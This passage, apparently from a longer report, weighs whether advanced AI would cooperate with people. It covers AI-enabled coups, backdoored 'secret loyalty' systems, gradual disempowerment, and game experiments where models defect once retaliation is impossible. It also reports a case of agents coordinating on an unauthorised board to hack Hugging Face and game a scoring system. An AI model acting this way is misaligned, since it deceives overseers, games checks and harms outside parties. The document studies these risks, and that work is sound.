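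In the most durable partnerships, one side can also lose its independence. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. They have since lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own. People who became as closely tied to AI might be safe for a very long time, but they could not leave if the terms of the partnership got worse.

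## Whether rulers with advanced AI would still need their people

The sixth premise of the hopeful argument, that power rests on many people, could fail even if AI never pursued goals of its own. An AI that did exactly what a president or a company's founder asked could do the work that now gives everyone else some leverage over the powerful, and the violence would then come from other humans.

### Why rulers have had to bargain

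In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked how a single tyrant could dominate millions of people. He answered that the tyrant has only the eyes, hands and feet that his subjects lend him, and would fall if they stopped serving him. In 1973 the American political scientist Gene Sharp developed this idea into a theory of nonviolent action, arguing that a ruler's power consists of things other people supply, including labour, skills, information and a willingness to punish the disobedient.

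In March 1920, mutinous troops occupied Berlin's government quarter and made a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. The regular army declined to fight him, but civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers held a general strike. He gave up after four days. But a few refusals aren't enough. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders cleared the streets by force.

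Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), focuses on the winning coalition, the supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. This might be nearly half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers, officials and rich families in a dictatorship.

Suppose a ruler can either spend 1 million units on courts, schools and clean water, which are worth 4 units to every citizen, or pay 4 units directly to each supporter needed to stay in power. Direct payments are cheaper if the ruler needs fewer than 250,000 supporters. If the ruler needs 500,000, the payments would cost 2 million, so public services are the cheaper way to keep them loyal. If the ruler needs only 1,000, the payments would cost 4,000, and the ruler could keep the rest of the million.

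AI that could replace officers and officials would shrink the coalition further. The few remaining members would probably include whoever could change the AI's instructions, and they could demand far more than 4 units each. Everyone else would have little to bargain with.

### What AI would have to replace

Soldiers are the most important check on a ruler because they can refuse to shoot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a police force and army of drones and robots that followed every order. Even a partly automated army would weaken this check. If each operator could direct 100 armed drones, and each drone replaced one soldier, a ruler would need 1,000 willing people instead of 100,000.

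Officials can resist a ruler by leaking plans, delaying orders or striking. AI that drafted regulations, processed tax returns and paid the police would make this resistance less damaging, and it could also watch the officials who remained. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state with advanced AI might be able to predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government.

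Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of schooling and political rights to governments' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. Taxpayers can put pressure on a government by working less. Suppose people's work provides 80% of a government's revenue. If a tenth of them stop working in protest, the government loses 8% of its revenue. If AI companies provide 95% and people's work only 5%, the same protest costs the government 0.5%.

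These checks needn't disappear together. While AI still needs human mechanics, so does a ruler who relies on it.

### Seizing power with few helpers

People planning a coup have to convince soldiers that it will succeed, since few want to join the losing side. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners had tanks in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

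In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without this kind of support. A head of government might insist that the army's AI systems obey him personally, then order them to help him ignore a court or cancel an election. The people who build an AI might give it a secret loyalty to them, so that it passed every test and served the army well until it controlled enough weapons to help them seize power. If it also helped to build later systems, it might pass the loyalty on to those. Or a company with a large lead might keep its best AI to itself and set many copies to work on hacking, weapons and strategy, while its opponents had only weaker systems to help them respond.

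Davidson also discussed the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Personal loyalty to a head of government seems the hardest of these to guard against, because at first it would look much like an army's ordinary duty to obey its government. A secret loyalty, by contrast, takes technical skill to create and is a crime that an inspector could in principle discover.

Rulers might also regret relying on AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, says that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use humans to control it, which would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because it can move across borders, is hard to punish and can only imitate loyalty. These risks might make a careful ruler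 hesitate, but people have taken enormous risks to gain power. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, it would already have an army to use against the public.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think most people could lose power without anyone planning it. They call this gradual disempowerment. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so can charge less. People then earn less and spend less. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so companies now produce mainly what ordinary people want. As people's share of spending falls, companies have more reason to produce what AI firms and their owners want.

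Governments face similar pressure from rival states. They use AI to write and apply laws, and perhaps to judge cases. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and what existing ones mean. Crime and corruption might fall, so each step could look like an improvement. People could stay rich for a long time while their influence shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford food.

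Giving everyone an income from AI profits would reduce poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could weaken people's political position. People living on this income would rely on the government for money instead of funding it through their taxes.

They think that this economic dependence may do more than elections to make governments serve people, but admit that its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and still receive a great deal from democratic governments, which suggests that votes influence governments even without economic dependence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people lose power, points out that they all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted as this happens. Millions of unemployed voters might well interrupt it by electing governments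 that restrict AI. They would have to do this while their votes still mattered, and governments would worry about falling behind countries without restrictions.

### What oil wealth suggests

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare a government funded by AI with a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose their reasons to pay wages and fund schools and welfare. People may still want human teachers, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and still takes people to extract and guard.

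Rentier states differ greatly, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. So *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, is wrong to list Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

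The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to how much rulers feared revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he began to build a welfare state. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but find it discouraging, since surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt much less threatening.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* is the standard statistical study. Ross suggested three ways oil money could hinder democracy. A government that has it can tax people less, so they may demand less say in how it spends. It can also afford more police, and its economy can grow without the education and skilled jobs that have helped people elsewhere to organise. According to Developing World Politics' *The Paradox of Plenty and Democracy* (2012), Ross found that oil inhibits democracy outside the Middle East too, even where exports are fairly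 small, and he found tentative support for all three explanations.

But comparisons between countries can mislead, since a weak state might depend on oil and be undemocratic without one causing the other. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead followed each country over time and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed their data and replied that this may be true of the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until governments in developing countries gained control of it in the 1970s.

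In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross considers the evidence robust that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer, though he says researchers disagree about why. Most other minerals don't seem to have this effect. If Andersen and Ross are right about the timing, the effect depends largely on whether the money reaches the government without passing through citizens' hands. AI profits would reach it that way if a few companies earned them and paid most of the tax. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, by Drago and Laine's figures, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

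Norway shows that a country can have oil and remain democratic. Before it found oil, it had free elections, working courts, a critical press and a civil service with little corruption. Its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, adds the example of Botswana, which grew rich on diamonds, and stresses that the differences between resource-rich countries are more interesting than the average effect of resource wealth.

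The research on oil is therefore more worrying for people who already live under an autocrat than for people in an established democracy. But Norway's success can't show whether good institutions would survive under a government that needed almost nobody, because Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil and still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

### Spreading AI among many holders

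If many people and organisations had powerful AI, no ruler could count on being the only one who had it. Drago and Laine compare this to the spread of iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, but iron was common enough to arm large armies, and economic inequality fell. They want AI that ordinary people can own and use to earn money. They also want strong defences against attacks that use AI, because a catastrophe could persuade the public to hand control to a single authority.

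But wide access doesn't make power equal. If everyone can run the same AI but the government has a million times as many chips, the government can still plan, watch and fight on a far larger scale. Wide access also makes dangerous abilities harder to monitor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold those who make them to account. Sharing AI would not prevent gradual disempowerment either, because that requires only that competing organisations each prefer AI to people.

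### AI that refuses orders

AI that replaces soldiers could, like them, refuse to shoot. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that developers should design AI agents to reject illegal orders, even when obeying would benefit the person giving them. Human agents already have a similar duty to obey the law, whatever their employer wants. A central bank run by such an AI would have refused Kapp as firmly as the bank's officials did. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) favours AI that accepts the law as binding for its own sake, partly because people might be unable to punish an AI more capable than they are.

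*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its AI system, Claude, to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* says that the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request.

The comparison with soldiers has limits. Soldiers decide separately, so a general has to win over many of them, but copies of one AI would probably all refuse or all obey. Someone who found a way to retrain one copy could retrain the rest. A ruler might also change the law before giving the orders. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament, and an AI that simply followed the law would then have obeyed him. Claude's instructions refer to legitimacy,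 which is broader than legality, but Anthropic wrote them and can rewrite them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that a true constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, which isn't the purpose of Anthropic's document.

A dispute in 2026 gave some idea of how much a supplier can constrain a government by refusing its demands. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic wouldn't allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August, a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026).

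The ruling didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June. It also reported that an appeals court had left separate restrictions on Anthropic in place during another case. So the courts gave Anthropic some protection, but the Pentagon could still look for a more willing supplier. A refusal built into AI would restrain a government much more if every capable system shared it.

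### Rules and property settled in advance

People could also set limits while governments still depend on them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends laws that automatically end emergency uses of AI, independent boards that can withdraw permission for a system, and compulsory public reports on how the state uses AI. *Position* similarly argues for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to spend the revenue on citizens. Norway's history supports acting early, since its institutions were in place before the oil money arrived.

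A board's decision matters only if someone carries it out. Today, officials and, as a last resort, police do this. If AI had replaced them, the decision would take effect only if the AI obeyed the board over the president. Legal limits and AI that refuses unlawful orders would therefore be much stronger together than either alone.

Citizens who owned land or shares in AI companies might also keep some influence by spending the income on lawyers, newspapers and election campaigns. Drago and Laine expect people with a lot of capital when AI replaces labour to keep a permanent advantage, so ownership would have to be widespread before then. Even widespread ownership gives people less power over rulers than work does, because a strike can stop production, while selling shares in protest only passes them to someone else.

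Money that people receive through the state is easier to take away. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. When oil prices fell and the state ran short of money in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, even though most residents can vote.

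## What AI systems have done when they could cooperate or take

Most of the evidence for and against the hopeful argument comes from human history or from theoretical models of a rational AI. Researchers have also begun giving existing AI systems a choice between cooperating and cheating. Most of these experiments use language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers describe a game in writing, ask a model for its move, and ask again with a record of the earlier rounds. If greater ability made AI more cooperative, more capable models should cooperate more, regardless of which company trained them or how the researchers worded the game.

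### Whether more capable models cooperate more

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 51,906 trials of 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People who play a single round cooperate about 37% of the time. The models differed much less in games that call for coordination or for reasoning several steps ahead, so differences in skill don't seem to explain the gap in cooperation. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning ability.

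Better reasoning might even make models less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. When all seven share a pool, each token given produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only about 0.23 to the giver, so each agent does best by keeping its own tokens while the others give. Yet everyone ends the round with 32 tokens if all give everything and only 20 if nobody gives. Agents could also join a group whose members spent further tokens on rewarding or punishing one another.

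The ordinary models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design gave 18.3. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, but OpenAI's two ordinary models gave more than any of them, so the developer alone can't explain the difference.

More reasoning didn't always reduce giving. With one model, o3-mini, the average gift rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as the researchers increased its reasoning. The 12.6 figure comes from a single run, in which the agents also punished each other heavily. Each agent in that run earned about 37 tokens a round, including the 20 it received to use on rewards and punishments. Each would have earned 40 if nobody had given any tokens or punished anyone.

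*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether AI agents cooperate when they have no incentive to cheat. Each group had ten agents running the same model, and each agent held information that others needed for their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sending it, and all were instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. Each of eight models played the 20-round game five times. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible output, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. Capability and output were almost uncorrelated across the eight models (r = 0.16), but with so few models the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

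Low output can also result from playing badly, so Yadav and colleagues ran a version in which software made all the requests and the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% of the best possible output and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 91%, but OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 reached only 17% and 15%. The two OpenAI models were about equally bad at sharing in this version, despite the large difference in their overall results. This measure is imperfect because the automatic requests seem to have changed o3-mini's behaviour. It had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. A small payment for sharing raised the output of models that had withheld information.

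Comparisons of older or weaker models with newer or stronger ones from the same developer point in different directions.

| Older or weaker model | Newer or stronger model | Measure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini: 50% | GPT-5 Mini: 6% | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Affonso |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 57% | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Affonso |
| Claude Haiku models: 39–40% | Larger Claude models: 69–72% | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Affonso |
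| GPT-4o mini: 74% | o1-mini: 27% | Share of tokens given to the pool | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues |
| o3-mini: 17% | o3: 15% | Output with automatic requests | Yadav and colleagues |

Google's models have become more cooperative as they have advanced, while OpenAI's small models have become less so. Size may matter within a generation, since OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. But so far, how a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are. That is encouraging to the extent that companies can train AI to cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect AI to become cooperative merely by becoming more capable.

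### When the other side can't retaliate

Critics of the hopeful argument expect a superhuman AI to take what it wants once people can no longer punish it. Games can imitate this in a small way by letting a player cheat when its partner will probably have no chance to respond. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each run once. Models played against one another and against simple programmed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. The payoffs were the same as in the sale that no court would enforce.

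The models were told how likely each match was to end after any given round. The two monthly traders did better by being honest at a discount factor of 0.9, which corresponds to a 10% chance of ending, and by cheating at 0.25, which corresponds to a 75% chance.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
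| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini followed the incentives almost perfectly, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating even when it was no longer beneficial. In the longer matches, where cooperation was beneficial, an older Gemini model cooperated less than the newer one, at rates of 63% and 47%. Payne and Alloui-Cros didn't test the older model in the shortest matches, so the tournaments don't show whether the newer one was also more likely to cheat when cheating was safe.

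The tournaments also tested whether cooperation spreads, by giving strategies that scored well in one phase more copies in the next. GPT-4o mini, a cooperative model, maintained its numbers only when partners were likely to meet again. When matches were long, it grew from two copies to three and Gemini stayed at two. In the shortest matches, it died out and Gemini grew from two copies to 16 out of 24.

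When players know which round is last, they can defect in it without fear of retaliation. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. The first nine rounds would have given an observer little warning of this. An AI that keeps its contracts until it can manage without people would follow the same pattern.

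Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it simply fails to consider that the other player can't retaliate after the last round. If it does value cooperation, its training succeeded in that respect, but this isn't evidence that an AI with other values would gain more by cooperating than by taking.

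### How much the wording and the role matter

Adding a single sentence to a model's instructions can change whether it cooperates. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a player that cheated once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in the third round.

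Results for the same model also differ widely between studies. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's long matches but 50% of the time in Affonso's games. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 85% and 28.5%. Affonso's players knew which round was the last and faced different opponents, and his prompts gave the moves neutral labels. Any of these differences might explain the gaps. Neither study's figures are a general measure of how cooperative a model is.

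The role that researchers assign may matter even more. Claude Sonnet 4 shared information readily when Yadav and colleagues told it to help its group. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cast Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of nuclear powers. The three models played 21 simulated crises over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games.

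At least one side crossed that threshold in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other backed down 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war was rarer. It happened three times, and in two of those cases the model had chosen a less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents turned into an all-out strike.

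Claude also built a reputation for doing what it announced, then exploited it. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at the highest levels, it went further 60% of the time than it had announced.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, usually because it held back while they escalated. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change in its behavior. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned restraint in training but abandoned it when restraint meant certain defeat, though he had no access to the details of that training.

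These crises are weak evidence that AI prefers violence to cooperation. Under the rules, the side that escalated further usually gained territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so the game left out most of what makes peace attractive in Fearon's model. In some scenarios, leaders were also told that the opportunity might never return. Payne had no human players in the same simulation, so we can't conclude from the high rate of nuclear use that people would have done better. The games do show that a model that helps willingly in one setting may fight hard in another.

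### Agents that cooperated against an outsider

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board, running in separate, closed-off environments. The agents spent much of their effort trying to get the test's scoring system to accept cheats.

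The agents shared discoveries and kept a joint project going for days, and a study of teamwork might well have counted this as impressive cooperation. But like the shareholders of the Dutch East India Company, they cooperated to take something from outsiders, in this case Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any of it. A test that measured only how well AIs work together would not show whether they were taking from others.

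At least one agent said that another seemed to be doing something malicious and refused to take part, but this didn't stop the attack. So even closely related agents may not always act as one. That could help people, because an agent that refuses might also warn them.

Investigators from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI to study the incident. They learned a good deal about what the agents did, but it is harder to explain why. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper investigations of such cases, including whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. If training had taught the agents to get a high score by any available means, the attack would be evidence about that training and not about intelligence in general.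 One incident also can't show how often agents pass up similar chances.

### What results would count

None of the models in these experiments far exceeds people at nearly every task, and none could win a real conflict with humanity. A weak AI has reason to cooperate whatever its goals, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it were stronger. The points in the games also couldn't be exchanged for anything, so a model that cheated or shared in a game might act differently with real resources, such as a power station.

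If more capable models cooperated more, that would support the hopeful view, provided the pattern appeared in models from many developers, survived changes in wording and training, and continued when cheating was safe and profitable. It would support the critics' view if more capable models were consistently quicker to notice and take chances to cheat safely and profitably. Gemini's behaviour in last rounds fits the critics' view and Claude's fits the hopeful one, but either model's behaviour could reverse after its developer's next round of training.

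In most of the games, a player that cheats may lose its partner's trust, but it can't replace the partner, which is the option that matters most in the dispute about seizure. Researchers could add this option to the prisoner's dilemma by letting a player take 5 points, remove its partner for good, and then collect w points in every later round from a machine that does the partner's work. At a discount factor of 0.9, honest trade is worth 30 points and removal is worth 5 + 9w. Trade is therefore better if w is 1, when removal is worth 14, but removal is better if w is 3, when it is worth 32.

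If more capable models traded when w was 1 but removed their partners when w was 3, they would be behaving as the critics fear. If they traded in both cases, that would suggest something besides profit restrained them, and researchers would need to find out whether it came from training that a misaligned AI might lack. Neither result would show how large w will be in the real economy, because the researchers choose its value in the experiment.

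Evidence from real work would be harder to dismiss than evidence from games. AI agents already write software and handle accounts for companies, and some of them will have chances to steal or cheat without anyone noticing. Companies could record how often such chances arise and how often agents take them, then compare the rates for more and less capable systems. These records would still come from AIs that people could shut down afterwards, so they couldn't settle what an AI would do if nobody could shut it down.
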